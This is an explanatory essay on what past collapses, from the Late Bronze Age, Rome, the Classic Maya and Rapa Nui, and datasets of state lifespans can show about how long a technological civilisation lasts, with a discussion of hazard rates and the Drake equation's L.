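# Past societal collapses as evidence about the long-run survival of a technological civilisation

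## The question and the simplest argument from history

States, empires and whole regional societies have ended many times over the past five thousand years, but farming, cities and metalworking have never disappeared worldwide since they became widespread. Historians, archaeologists, statisticians and philosophers have used this record to ask how long today's global civilisation will last, meaning the single connected system of production, trade and knowledge to which almost every country belongs. It is a technological civilisation, which is a society with industry, applied science and the means to keep both going. No technological civilisation has ended, so any estimate of how long one lasts has to rely on evidence from other, often very different, societies.

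### Averaging the lifespans of past civilisations

The simplest way to use the historical record is to average how long past civilisations lasted. The science writer Michael Shermer did this in *Why ET Hasn't Called* (2002) for 60 civilisations, including Sumer and Babylonia, eight dynasties of Egypt, six civilisations of Greece, nine dynasties of China and six modern states of Europe and America. Their durations added up to 25,234 years, an average of 420.6 years each (Shermer later printed 420.5). The 28 that came after the fall of Rome averaged 304.5 years.

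Shermer wanted these averages for the Drake equation. The radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it down in 1961 to estimate N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that a radio telescope could detect: N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L. The first six terms are the rate at which suitable stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, and the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then communicating technology. Multiplying these six gives the number of such civilisations that appear each year, and L is the average number of years each one lasts.

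With the values Shermer chose for the first six terms, 0.008 civilisations appear each year, or one every 125 years, so N is 0.008 times L. If L is 50,000 years, about the mean of the estimates Shermer found in the literature, the galaxy holds 400 civilisations at any time. If L is 420.6 years, it holds 3.4, and if L is 304.5 years, 2.4. Shermer thought these small numbers explained much of why nobody has heard from any of them.

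The figure for N deserves little weight. Drake recalls in *Reflections on the Equation* that the aim was to estimate how many civilisations there were to detect and so show serious searchers the size of their task. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) points out that the formula gives only a steady-state average and can produce almost any number, depending on its inputs. Shermer's claim about L is the part of his argument that matters for our own future. Astronomers treated L as the least certain term, which perplexed Shermer because it seemed to be the one term for which history supplies "copious empirical data". Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, still cite Shermer for the statement that civilisations on Earth typically last for centuries.

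### What the average measures

The Han dynasty ruled China, with one short interruption, from 202 BC until AD 220, when its last emperor abdicated. Three rival kingdoms then divided the country. In a count that treats each dynasty as a civilisation, the Han is one civilisation that ended after roughly four hundred years, close to Shermer's average. But technology survived the end of the Han, both in China and elsewhere. People in the three kingdoms went on farming, casting iron and writing in the same script, and smiths in Rome and Persia were unaffected.

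Shermer had some grounds for counting the dynasties separately. In *Introducing Collapse*, the archaeologist Guy Middleton (2017) recommends thinking of China's dynasties as distinct political entities, often rivals, rather than successive versions of one thing. It is therefore reasonable to count nine dynasties as nine states, but L is not the lifespan of a state. In *Mistakes in the Drake Equation*, the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin (2018) notes that the Drake equation in effect defines a civilisation as a species that has radio telescopes, and by that definition there was none on Earth before the 1930s. The only known case is therefore about ninety years old and has not ended. A reader named Adrian Schubert made the same complaint in a comment on Shermer's column, writing that we do not yet have even a single reliable data point.

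Shermer answers a version of this objection in *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*, an essay written after Drake's death in 2022. He calls it cogent that technology might outlive any particular civilisation once a species has it, but replies that a specific political and economic entity, not civilisation in the abstract, starts and pays for the search for aliens. If that entity disappears, he argues, contact will not happen. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a single research programme, which can end when its funding does. It is much weaker for the lifetime of radio astronomy on Earth, which would end only if every state with a telescope stopped and no successor could take up the work.

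The arithmetic also has a smaller fault. In his 2002 column, Shermer measured each civilisation from its beginning to its "demise or the present", so he counted surviving societies as though they had ended that year. A state founded in 1776 could contribute at most 226 years. Shermer read the lower average after Rome (304.5 years, against about 522 for the 32 earlier cases) as a sign that L shrinks as societies become more modern and technological. Some of that drop occurs only because recent societies have not had time to last as long.

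One could estimate how long technological civilisations last without using human history, from the fact that we have detected no others. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) suppose that the galaxy has about a million Earth-like habitable planets, that each supports life for about five billion years, and that each produces a technological civilisation once. If these civilisations last L years on average, the expected number alive at any moment is 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000, or L / 5,000. If we are alone, that number should be no more than about one, so L should be no more than about 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is a constraint, not a prediction. It is also a soft constraint, because the limit rises to 500,000 years if only one such planet in a hundred produces a technological civilisation.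 We could have detected no others because civilisations die young or because they hardly ever arise, so the historical record remains the main source of evidence about how societies end.

### Four events that share a name

Part of the difficulty is the word "collapse", which writers apply to at least four different events:

- The end of a government. A state (centralised institutions that impose rules on the population of a territory and take resources from it) falls to conquest, a coup, a rival dynasty or its own disintegration.
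- The loss of a society's complexity. Offices, cities, specialised trades and long-distance exchange shrink or vanish, and people live in smaller and simpler units.
- The loss of technological civilisation worldwide. Humanity survives, but no society anywhere can keep up industry and applied science.
- Human extinction.

Archaeologists mostly use "collapse" to mean a loss of complexity, and the definition they cite most often is Joseph Tainter's, from *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), which Middleton quotes at length. Tainter says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". The society must have been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so the break-up of Charlemagne's empire does not qualify; Tainter calls it an unsuccessful attempt at empire building. The loss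 must also be substantial and take no more than a few decades. Tainter classes slower or milder losses as weakness and decline. Complexity, according to Roman (2023) in *Theories and Models*, covers social ranks, specialised occupations, central control, rule of law, monumental building and art, flows of information, trade and redistribution, and a single political unit that holds a large territory together.

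That list omits mass death. Jared Diamond's popular book *Collapse* (2005) includes it, defining collapse as a drastic fall in population or complexity, or both, over a considerable area and for a long time. The two definitions select different cases. The Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but, as Middleton observes, Europe's states survived it. On Hispaniola, the Taino population fell from over three million to a tiny fraction of that within decades after 1492, and the Taino also lost most of their political organisation and language. Tainter's definition fits the question about technological civilisation better, because industry depends on organisation and specialised skill as well as on numbers of people. It also allows deaths to be measured separately.

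Evidence about one of the four events may be of little use in judging the next. Governments often end with little loss of complexity. When the Tang replaced the Sui in China in AD 618, for example, they kept much of the existing administration. A society can also lose complexity while the wider culture survives. States and empires rose and fell in Mesopotamia for some three thousand years, yet scribes there may still have been writing cuneiform as late as the third century AD. There is no precedent for the collapse of one society leading to the loss of technological civilisation everywhere, because other societies have always survived elsewhere. Humans could also survive the loss of industry, since they lived without it for nearly all of their existence.

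Extinction would also end every government and all industry, so it cannot be more probable than the loss of technological civilisation. But this ordering does not show how often a smaller collapse would lead to a worse one today. Historians can count hundreds of fallen governments and dozens of collapsed societies, but those counts do not show it either. Rahvar and Rouhani suggest that in a highly connected world the entire planet could share the fate that once befell single civilisations. That may be right, but the claim is about how connections spread damage, so the lifespans of less connected societies cannot confirm it.

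### From a lifespan to a yearly risk

Suppose all the same that someone has a good set of lifespans for the right kind of thing. Turning them into a forecast takes some simple mathematics. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that something ends, given that it has lasted until then. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that it lasts at least t years. To survive for t years a society must survive each year in turn, so if h is the same every year the probability is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times. For a small h this is very close to

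S(t) = exp(−ht)

and the average lifespan is 1/h. Lifespans that follow this formula are memoryless: the hazard does not change with age, so a state that has stood for three hundred years has the same chance of another century as one founded yesterday.

A society with a constant collapse hazard of 0.5% a year lasts 1/0.005, or 200, years on average. Its chance of lasting a century is exp(−0.5), or about 61%, falling to 37% for two centuries and less than 1% for a thousand years. Half of all such societies collapse within 139 years, which is less than the average because a few long-lived ones raise it. If lifespans are memoryless, Shermer's average of 420.6 years implies a hazard of 0.24% a year and a 79% chance of lasting a century. His average of 304.5 years for societies since Rome implies 0.33% and 72%.

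Blanco and colleagues use a fixed yearly hazard of this kind in their simulations of ten possible futures for civilisation on Earth. Their most dangerous scenario, a high-technology world prone to cascading failures, has h = 0.005, the same figure as in the example; in several others h is zero. They chose these values to fit the story of each scenario rather than estimating them from past collapses, and they describe h as a narrative-level judgment. The difficulty in using the formula is finding a value for h.

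The result also depends on the assumption that hazards stay constant. If every state lasted exactly 200 years, the average would again be 200, but every state would survive its first century and none would reach its third. People are somewhat like this, since their risk of death rises with age. For other things, the risk may fall with age. Roman describes "Lindy's law", by which the expected future of an idea or an institution grows with the time it has already survived. All these patterns can have the same average, so Shermer's 420.6 years does not by itself give a probability of surviving the next century, even for a state.

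The hazard for one state also does not carry over to a world of many. If ten states each had an independent hazard of 0.5% a year, and no state that ended was replaced, each would have a 39% chance of ending within a century, but the chance of all ten ending would be about one in 11,000. Modern states are far from independent, since they share suppliers, financial systems and the effects of one another's wars, so the true figure for a connected world could be much higher. The size of the difference depends on how failures spread, which cannot be inferred from a list of separate lifespans.

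### What the argument needs

An argument from past collapses to the future of global civilisation therefore has to get several things right, and Shermer's average skips most of them:

1. Sound cases. Each entry must record the same kind of event, with a defensible start and end date. A dynasty that lost its throne and a society that lost its cities should not go into one average unmarked, and societies that are still alive need separate treatment.
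2. An unbiased record. If short-lived or obscure societies left fewer traces, the known cases are not a fair sample of all the cases there were.
3. Causes that still operate. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2006), in *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, looking at other attempts to draw numbers for L from human history, warns that a graph is not a mechanism. Without knowing what produced a pattern, nobody can tell whether it will continue.
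4. A defensible comparison with the present. Someone has to choose a reference class, the set of cases with which to compare today's civilisation, and a class of agrarian kingdoms may give a very different answer from a class of connected trading systems.
5. An account of recovery. Zubrin sees little doubt that, short of extinction, global civilisation would be back within a thousand years of a nuclear war, but offers no evidence for the figure. In the simulations by Blanco and colleagues, civilisations collapse and restart, and the least fortunate are active for about 38% of a thousand-year span. Whether a collapse ends a technological civilisation or only interrupts it can change its total lifetime far more than a modest error in the hazard rate.

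## What ended and what continued in four well-known collapses

To count collapses, we first have to establish what each one destroyed. Four cases come up often: the Late Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean, the western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya cities of the southern lowlands, and Rapa Nui (Easter Island). They differ greatly in what happened to government, cities, population, trade and living conditions, in how long the change took, and in who nearby carried on. Rapa Nui, the island most often used as a warning, probably never had the collapse it is known for.

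### The Late Bronze Age, about 1200 BC

In the thirteenth century BC, four large states dominated the Near East: Egypt, the Hittite Empire in Anatolia (now Turkey), Assyria in northern Mesopotamia and Babylonia in the south. The Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece and Crete were much smaller, and each was centred on a palace. These powers fought one another but also traded, partly because their armies needed bronze, which is made from copper and tin, and the two metals almost never occur in the same place. Between about 1220 and 1170 BC, many important sites burned or fell into ruin, and most of the major states collapsed or declined. The ancient historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *The Late Bronze Age Collapse, A Very Brief Introduction* (2026), judges that this came closer to an end of civilisation than anything else in Mediterranean history, and was worse than the fall of Rome in the West.

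The Late Bronze Age collapse did not hit every state equally. In *Resilience and Rebirth*, the archaeologist Eric Cline (2024) compares eight societies and finds that two of them, the Hittites and the Mycenaeans, collapsed almost completely. The Hittites abandoned their capital, Hattusa, and only small successor city-states kept parts of their culture. The Mycenaean palaces and script disappeared, though Greeks went on worshipping gods with the same names. Egypt survived as a weaker power. Assyria and Babylonia kept their social systems, but according to *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, a Science News review of Cline's book, they needed centuries to regain their former standing. The Phoenicians and Cypriots gained. The Phoenicians, in coastal cities of what is now mostly Lebanon, took over sea routes from ports that attackers had sacked, and Cypriot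 metalworkers helped start an iron industry.

The population figures are much less secure than the political history. In his essay *The rewards of ruin*, Luke Kemp cites losses of 40 to 60% across Greece and up to 75% in Babylonia, but warns that such numbers are highly uncertain and probably too high. Researchers usually infer them from genetic diversity or from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in each period, and neither method easily distinguishes deaths from migration. Oddly, the largest estimated loss is for Babylonia, which Cline counts among the resilient states. The estimate may be wrong. If it is right, a state can survive the loss of most of its population, so a government's survival is not evidence that its people came through safely.

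Some of the destruction is doubtful too. Millek (2023), in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, re-examined the sites that scholars had listed as destroyed around 1200 BC and found three common errors. Some destructions belonged to other dates, and others rested on citations that did not support them. In other cases, excavators had assumed a destruction because the site had a layer from about the right time, even where the only burning was in a single room or came from everyday use of a hearth. Millek concludes that the period was slower and less dramatic than most accounts suggest, and no more violent than the centuries before it. This weakens the popular picture of a wave of burning cities from Greece to Egypt, but much evidence besides burning shows that the Hittite Empire and the Mycenaean palaces ended.

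### The western Roman Empire

The Roman government in the West collapsed over most of a century. Civil wars had already split the empire in the third century, and it had partly recovered in the fourth. During the fifth, the western provinces passed to Germanic kings, and the last emperor in Italy lost his throne in AD 476. The new kingdoms inherited Roman traditions but could tax and organise far less. The Church grew stronger, most people kept their language and religion, and the eastern half of the empire continued under its own emperors in Constantinople.

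The best evidence for what happened to everyone else comes from archaeologists, who collect broken pottery across large areas of farmland and use it to date the settlements that once stood there. In the third part of ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), a series of essays, Devereaux reports that the number of settlements in much of the West fell from the late third or fourth century onwards, often by half or more. One survey near Rome, cited by the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, shows a fall of three quarters. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to about 30,000.

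Neither figure is a death toll. Villagers in the sixth century used fewer pots and built in wood and thatch instead of brick and tile, so surveyors miss more of their settlements. Many Romans left the city after the state stopped handing out free grain. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019) also places much of the rural decline in the late second century, after an epidemic that began in AD 165. That was three hundred years before the last western emperor, so the end of the state cannot explain all of the loss.

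Trade and living standards follow the political history more closely. At the empire's height, potters at La Graufesenque in southern France sold tableware as far away as Scotland, Libya and Portugal, and not only to the rich. The number of shipwrecks found roughly tracks the number of ships at sea, but wine and oil merchants switched from clay jars to wooden barrels, which rot and leave fewer traces. Stone cargoes don't rot, and the number of wrecks carrying them held steady until about AD 400, then dropped. The average cow stood 115.5 cm high before the Romans, 120 cm under them and 112 cm in the early Middle Ages. In Italy, deposits of animal bones, a sign of how much meat people ate, shrank fastest between 450 and 550.

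In the eastern Mediterranean, by comparison, wreck numbers recovered in the sixth century and fell more sharply after 650, by which time the eastern empire had lost Egypt and Syria. Trade declined in each half of the empire at about the time that half lost territory, so the political break-up probably caused some of the decline. Devereaux's explanation on ACOUP is that safe seas and a common currency had allowed regions to specialise, as southern Spain did in olive oil, and that farmers produced less when they had to go back to growing a little of everything.

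### The Classic Maya of the southern lowlands

The Maya never had a single government. By the seventh century, according to *Genomic insights on the ethno-history of the Maya and the ‘Ladinos’*, two rival alliances led by the cities of Tikal and Calakmul controlled much of the region. Over the next few centuries, royal government failed across the southern lowlands, in and around what is now northern Guatemala, and people left the great cities. Researchers disagree about the dates. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* puts the failure of political institutions between 750 and 950, while *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* gives about 800 to 1000. Dated carved monuments are some of the best evidence, and the Maya had stopped putting them up by 998.

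Estimates of population loss range widely, partly because the loss itself varied from place to place. *Conceptualizing socio‐hydrological drought processes* describes a simulation of how a Maya population might respond to drought. In one run, the population falls by 80% after a dry period around AD 830. In another, it falls less and recovers sooner. The 80% fall is a model result, and nobody has measured such a loss across the region. Archaeologists have found both patterns: Tikal and Calakmul emptied quickly, while communities in parts of Belize survived and even flourished.

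In an earlier essay for Aeon, Kemp calls the decline gradual and gives an increase in mortality of only 10 to 15%. Over enough time, an increase of that size could account for much of an 80% loss. In a farming population with 40 births and 40 deaths per thousand people each year, a 10 to 15% rise in deaths with no change in births would shrink the population by 0.4 to 0.6% a year. After two centuries it would have lost between 55 and 70% of its people, though no single generation would have seen a catastrophic loss. Migration could have emptied particular cities faster.

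*Northeast Yucatan hurricane activity during the Maya Classic and Postclassic periods* notes that northern Maya cities flourished while people abandoned the southern ones, even though the north is drier. Writing, trade and town life lasted until after the Spanish arrived in the sixteenth century. *Drought-Induced Civil Conflict Among the Ancient Maya* describes a populous network of trading towns that stretched across the Yucatán peninsula from the Gulf coast to the Caribbean in the fifteenth century, as the city of Mayapan declined.

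The Maya case fits Tainter's definition of collapse awkwardly. The loss of complexity in the south was large, but Middleton stresses that it took about two centuries rather than a few decades. Individual cities may meet the definition even though the region as a whole does not. A list of collapses therefore has to count the Maya as either one slow event or dozens of faster ones.

### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui lies 3,700 km west of South America and more than 1,900 km from the nearest inhabited island. Polynesian sailors settled it by about 1250, and their descendants carved its giant stone statues. Jared Diamond's *Collapse* made the island the leading example of a society that destroyed itself. In this account, often called the ecocide theory, the islanders cut down their forests to support statue building and a population that reached about 15,000. Without trees, they could no longer build canoes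 for long voyages. Food ran short, and in the 1600s famine, war and eventually cannibalism killed most of them and ended the carving. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that only 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there, 10 to 20% of the supposed peak.

The weak point in this account is the peak of 15,000 people, which no visitor saw. A small population in the 1700s could be the remnant of a large one, or it could always have been small. To distinguish these possibilities, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues sequenced the DNA of 15 islanders for *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024). The islanders had probably been born before the disasters of the 1860s, and their remains had reached a Paris museum by 1935. In a small population, chance makes certain genetic variants occur together unusually often, and the reshuffling of DNA in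 each generation gradually breaks up these associations. Researchers can therefore use the pattern of associations to estimate how many people were having children at different times in the past.

The genomes indicated that the population was at its lowest about when people first settled the island, then grew steadily. To check this, the team simulated many histories with a drop in population at settlement and a possible second drop in the 1600s, then compared the simulated genomes with the real ones. Histories with no second drop fitted best. Histories in which only 10 to 50% of the people survived the second drop did not fit, and neither did those with growth faster than 0.3% a year after settlement.

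That growth limit alone is hard to reconcile with the ecocide theory. At 0.3% a year, a population grows less than threefold between 1250 and 1600, so a peak of 15,000 would require more than 5,000 original settlers to have arrived by canoe. A population of 1,500 to 3,000 in 1722, when Europeans first came, would require only about 360 to 730 settlers.

A second method, based on how much DNA each person had inherited in identical copies from both parents, ruled out only the most extreme losses, in which a fifth or less of the population survived. The study could still have missed a loss of perhaps a quarter in the 1600s. The genomes also contain no information about trees, and Moreno-Mayar and colleagues accept that people changed the environment and that the rats they brought with them probably contributed. Kemp writes in the earlier Aeon essay that the islanders lived sustainably until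 the nineteenth century, but the genetic evidence can't establish that.

Recent archaeology supports the same conclusion as the genomes. In 2024, Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, plots that farmers covered with stones to protect the soil. They found far less of this farming than earlier researchers had assumed, and probably too little to feed the large populations in the older accounts. In 2020, Robert DiNapoli and colleagues modelled the dates of the stone platforms and found that islanders kept building them after Europeans arrived. Diamond was right about the deforestation, but the claim that it killed most of the population now has little support.

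A catastrophe did come later, in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders. The few who came home were not safe, and smallpox followed. By 1877 about 110 people were left, 93 to 96% fewer than visitors had estimated in the 1700s. This population loss, which outsiders caused, is the best documented of the four cases.

### Collapse or transformation

Many archaeologists and historians would object to calling some of these events collapses. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, who edited *Questioning Collapse*, prefer the word "resilience". They argue that societies change all the time and that it is hard to say when one has changed beyond recognition. The Maya and the people of Rapa Nui still exist. Middleton adds that journalists and some scientists present long, complicated changes as sudden disasters because disasters make better stories.

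Diamond found this unconvincing. Savage Minds' *questioning collapse* (2010) quotes his reply, in which he mocks calling "heart-warmingly resilient a society in which everyone ends up dead". He also has in mind societies that lose most of their people, or lose writing and state government for centuries. The existence of descendants is a very low standard of survival, because a society could meet it after almost any disaster short of extinction.

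Historians have argued for decades over whether Rome fell or changed. In the first part of ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), Devereaux describes the view that it changed as essentially the orthodoxy among medievalists, who can cite the survival of the Church, the Latin language and a thousand years of rulers who claimed some link to the empire. Ward-Perkins and other historians who work mainly from archaeology cite the loss of roof tiles and the smaller size of cattle. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A bishop in Gaul around 550 could still read the Latin classics, while the farmers outside his town had worse pots and smaller cattle than their ancestors.

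Cline argues that the period was one of both collapse and transformation, depending on the society. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt once claimed that ancient civilisations never come to a complete end, but Cline replies that the Hittite and Mycenaean systems did, while other societies in the same region adapted. Cline also worries that speaking only of "transition" hides how much people may have suffered.

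Material loss deserves more weight than cultural continuity in judging how long a technological civilisation lasts, because people could go on speaking English and practising Hinduism in a world that no longer made fertiliser or microchips. Middleton's complaint is justified in cases like the fall of the Han, since the loss of a government is not enough to show that a civilisation has ended. It is more useful to ask of each collapse which abilities people lost, over what area, and whether anyone nearby still had them.

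### Were people healthier afterwards?

Skeletal evidence complicates the account of material conditions. People who eat well and avoid serious illness in childhood tend to grow taller, so long bones give a rough record of health. Jongman and colleagues collected measurements from more than 10,000 men and women who lived in Roman territory between 500 BC and AD 750. Body size declined from about the second century BC, reached its lowest point in the late first century AD, near the height of Roman power, and then recovered, slowly at first and much faster from the fifth century. This overturned an earlier study by Jongman, based on far fewer skeletons, which had found that thigh bones became shorter in the fifth century. Devereaux, who had relied on the earlier study, added a correction to the essay.

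Kemp finds a similar pattern after the Bronze Age. Mycenaean kings were about 6 cm taller than their subjects, and men in the eastern Mediterranean grew taller after the palaces fell. One reason Kemp gives is that farmers who no longer paid tax in grain had more to eat and could vary their diet. Another is that infections spread less easily once people left the cities. Where many had died or moved away, the remaining workers could also ask for better wages.

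The Roman evidence conflicts with the idea that people grew larger because they had more food. Romans ate more meat and a wider range of fruit and vegetables when their bodies were smallest, and their diet worsened as their bodies grew larger. Jongman and colleagues therefore think disease is the most likely explanation. Romans lived in crowded cities connected by busy roads and sea routes, and they had little idea what made them ill. When the cities shrank, people became poorer but caught fewer diseases. *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire*, a reply to Devereaux on Book and Sword, says its author had never before met an ancient historian who knew this evidence and denied that health deteriorated badly under Rome.

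Cremation could also explain the trend. Many Romans cremated their dead until the first century AD, and the wealthy may have done so more often, which would leave mostly short, poor people in the sample from the empire's best years. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend. Devereaux takes the problem more seriously because wealth so strongly affected what people ate. The data are also thin for the eastern provinces, where the few skeletons from late antiquity show low or even declining scores.

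Smaller studies do not settle whether health improved or worsened after Roman rule. Quade and Gowland, in *Modelling Health during Societal Collapse*, examined 269 skeletons from Gaul, roughly modern France. Ten of the 13 Roman-period children they could assess were stunted, against 12 of 30 from the centuries after, but with so few children the difference could be chance. Men in northern Gaul after Roman rule had thigh bones 1.8 cm longer than those of Roman-period men. This result is clearer, but all the Roman-period skeletons came from the south, so some of the gap may be due to region rather than period. *Sex Differences in Frailty in Milan Over the Last 2000 Years* found slightly more signs of frailty after the Roman period than during it, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

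Any study of this kind has to rely on human remains, which creates a difficulty that specialists call the osteological paradox. *Frailty or resilience?* explains that the people in a cemetery are a biased sample of those who were once alive, because frail people die sooner. If life becomes harder and the smallest, sickest children no longer reach adulthood, the remaining adults may be taller on average even though nobody has become healthier. According to *From Optimism to Opportunity*, researchers have argued over how to deal with this problem since 1992, and some regard it as insurmountable.

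Even perfect measurements of the survivors would omit the people who died and the children they would have had. If half the people in a valley die and the rest grow two centimetres taller, the average height still improves. Wages and heights rose after the Black Death for much the same reason. Kemp accepts that survivors' gains explain part of the pattern, but argues that many of the missing had moved rather than died. In Syria's recent civil war, for instance, about twenty times as many people fled their homes as were killed. This is a fair point about the size of the losses, but better health among survivors still does not show whether a collapse was good for the population that went through it.

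The more recent cases are mixed. After the Somali government fell in 1991, infant mortality and extreme poverty fell more than in neighbouring countries. Conditions worsened after the Soviet Union broke up that same year. Quade and Gowland report that life expectancy for Russian men fell from 64 to 57 years between 1990 and 1994, and that estimates of the extra deaths range from one million to more than three million. Among native Siberian children, whose communities had depended on government shipments of food and medicine, the share with stunted growth rose from 34% to 61%. Whether people do better or worse after a state collapses seems to depend on whether it mostly took from them or kept them supplied. Most people in industrial countries today depend on the state for supplies more than a Roman peasant did.

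### The four cases side by side

| Case | Dates | What ended or shrank | Estimated population loss | What continued nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Bronze Age | About 1220–1170 BC | Hittite Empire and Mycenaean palaces ended; Egypt weakened | 40–60% in Greece, up to 75% in Babylonia; both doubtful | Assyria, Babylonia, Phoenician cities, Cyprus |
| Western Roman Empire | Fifth century AD, after earlier decline | Imperial government, much city life and long-distance trade | Rural sites often down by half or more; city of Rome down about 97%, partly through migration | Eastern empire, the Church |
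| Classic Maya, southern lowlands | About AD 750–1050 | Royal government and the great southern cities | Varied by place; 80% in one simulation | Northern cities, writing, trade |
| Rapa Nui | Supposedly the 1600s; in fact the 1860s | In the 1600s, forest but probably not population; in the 1860s, most of the population | Genomes count against a loss of half or more in the 1600s; about 110 people left by 1877 | Other Polynesian societies |

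All four collapses were regional. When the Mycenaean palaces burned, the Shang kings ruled northern China, where bronze casting was highly advanced. Persia had a powerful empire when the last western Roman emperor lost his throne, and Baghdad was one of the largest cities in the world while people were abandoning Tikal. Even the Bronze Age collapse, which struck several connected states within a few decades, spared others at its edges.

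## How long states and empires have lasted

Four collapses, however well studied, are too few to show how often states end. Estimating that rate requires long lists of states with start and end dates. Three studies have used such lists to test whether a state's risk of ending changes with age. Two found that the risk stays constant throughout an empire's life, while the third and largest found that it rises for about two centuries and then levels off. All three count terminations, meaning the recorded end of a state, whether by collapse, conquest, coup or change of dynasty.

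### Lifespans that look memoryless

In the 1970s the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled the sizes and dates of ancient empires. Samuel Arbesman used 41 of them, dating from between 3000 BC and AD 600, in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011). Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports that their lifespans roughly followed an exponential curve with a mean of 220 years, which implies that an empire of any age had about a 0.45% chance of ending each year. Arbesman accepted that more complicated curves, such as the gamma and log-normal, fitted better, but the exponential is simpler, with only one parameter to adjust.

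If lifespans are memoryless, the chance of lasting x + y years equals the chance of lasting x years multiplied by the chance of lasting y. The exponential is the only distribution with this property, according to *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data* (2018). Arbesman's list of 41 empires, reprinted in Discover, allows a rough test. Of the 41, 27 lasted at least one century, 18 at least two and 10 at least three. The survival rates for each successive century are 66%, 67% and 56%, which is close enough to constant for such small numbers.

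The exponential curve fits the first fifty years much less well. With a constant hazard and a mean of 220 years, about eight of the 41 empires should have ended before the age of 50. Only one did, a steppe empire listed as Yuen-Yuen, which lasted 30 years. Either young empires were unusually safe or short-lived ones seldom got onto the list. Gamma and log-normal curves probably did better because, unlike the exponential, they can allow for a shortage of early endings.

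*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years, using a database that economists had built to study trade. An empire here means any political entity with a ruling centre and at least one subordinate territory. The lifespans averaged 298 years, which implies a hazard of 0.34% a year. The median was 210 years, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the lifespans spread, was 310. Both are close to the values for a memoryless distribution with the same mean, which would have a median of 207 years and a standard deviation of 298.

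The second of these matches is weaker than it looks because it depends on two entries. The Pandyan dynasty of southern India and Elam, in what is now Iran, each lasted about 2,000 years on Ciliberti's dates. Without them, the mean drops to 277 years and the standard deviation to roughly 245. A standard deviation smaller than the mean suggests that states become somewhat more likely to end as they get older, although removing the longest-lasting entries from any sample will reduce its spread.

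Ciliberti suggests that empires compete with neighbours who are also changing, so each must keep adapting merely to hold its place. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, which Leigh Van Valen proposed for species in 1973. It would explain why a long-established empire is no safer than a new one, if the hazard is in fact constant.

### A risk that rises for two centuries

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used two larger datasets and came to a different conclusion. They took 324 states from MOROS (Mortality of States), which Luke Kemp compiled, and 291 polities, or political units, from Seshat, a databank in which archaeologists and historians record the features of past societies.

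The 324 states almost certainly cover the period from 2000 BC to AD 1800, although press accounts disagree. Washington State University, where one of the researchers works, announced that the states spanned five millennia. *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), published in Resource, the magazine of Scheffer's university in Wageningen, gives the last four millennia up to 1800. The BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), which Kemp helped to write, gives "3,000 years (from 2000BC to AD1800)", although those dates are 3,800 years apart. *Why civilizations collapse* (2024) gives both five millennia and a start date of 2000 BC. The BBC's start and end dates are more credible than the round numbers because they are more specific and agree with Resource. The five millennia may come from the full MOROS dataset, which has more than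 440 states and starts in 3100 BC.

Scheffer and colleagues left out recent states, partly because many still exist and partly because they thought modern states behave differently. They then applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. Wand (2024) reports in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that, for both datasets, a constant hazard (the same risk of ending at every age) predicts too many states ending young. Scheffer and colleagues ranked several alternatives by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In the best-ranked model, the hazard starts low, rises for about 200 years and then levels off.

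After childhood, a person's risk of death doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100. But on this account, a state's risk of ending stops rising, and a few states last many times longer than most. The same pattern appeared in Europe, the Americas and China, and it remained when Scheffer and colleagues excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families die out or quarrel over the succession. According to Resource, the form of government made very little difference.

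The study concludes that new states have "some benefit of youth", which fades over two centuries. If so, a state aged 300 is no more likely to end soon than one aged 200. Journalists have often turned the 200 years into a typical lifespan. Resource's headline does so, and *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Curry 2024) goes further by implying that the risk keeps rising after that age, although the article also quotes the study's conclusion.

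Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, has said that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years over the past two millennia. This is hard to reconcile with a risk of collapse that levels off with age, since some dynasties should then have lasted much longer. The limit also depends on counting the Han, who ruled for more than 400 years with an interruption, as two dynasties.

### Deciding when a state begins and ends

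Kemp (2024) and an assistant, Oscar Rousham, compiled the dates in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* by merging Taagepera's surveys, a four-volume encyclopedia of empires, a database of states since 1815 and the Seshat databank. They then checked most entries against other literature. To qualify, a state needed formal institutions that could impose rules, authority that did not depend on its ruler's charisma, and continuous rule over more than one city. They also considered how far experts agreed that it was a state.

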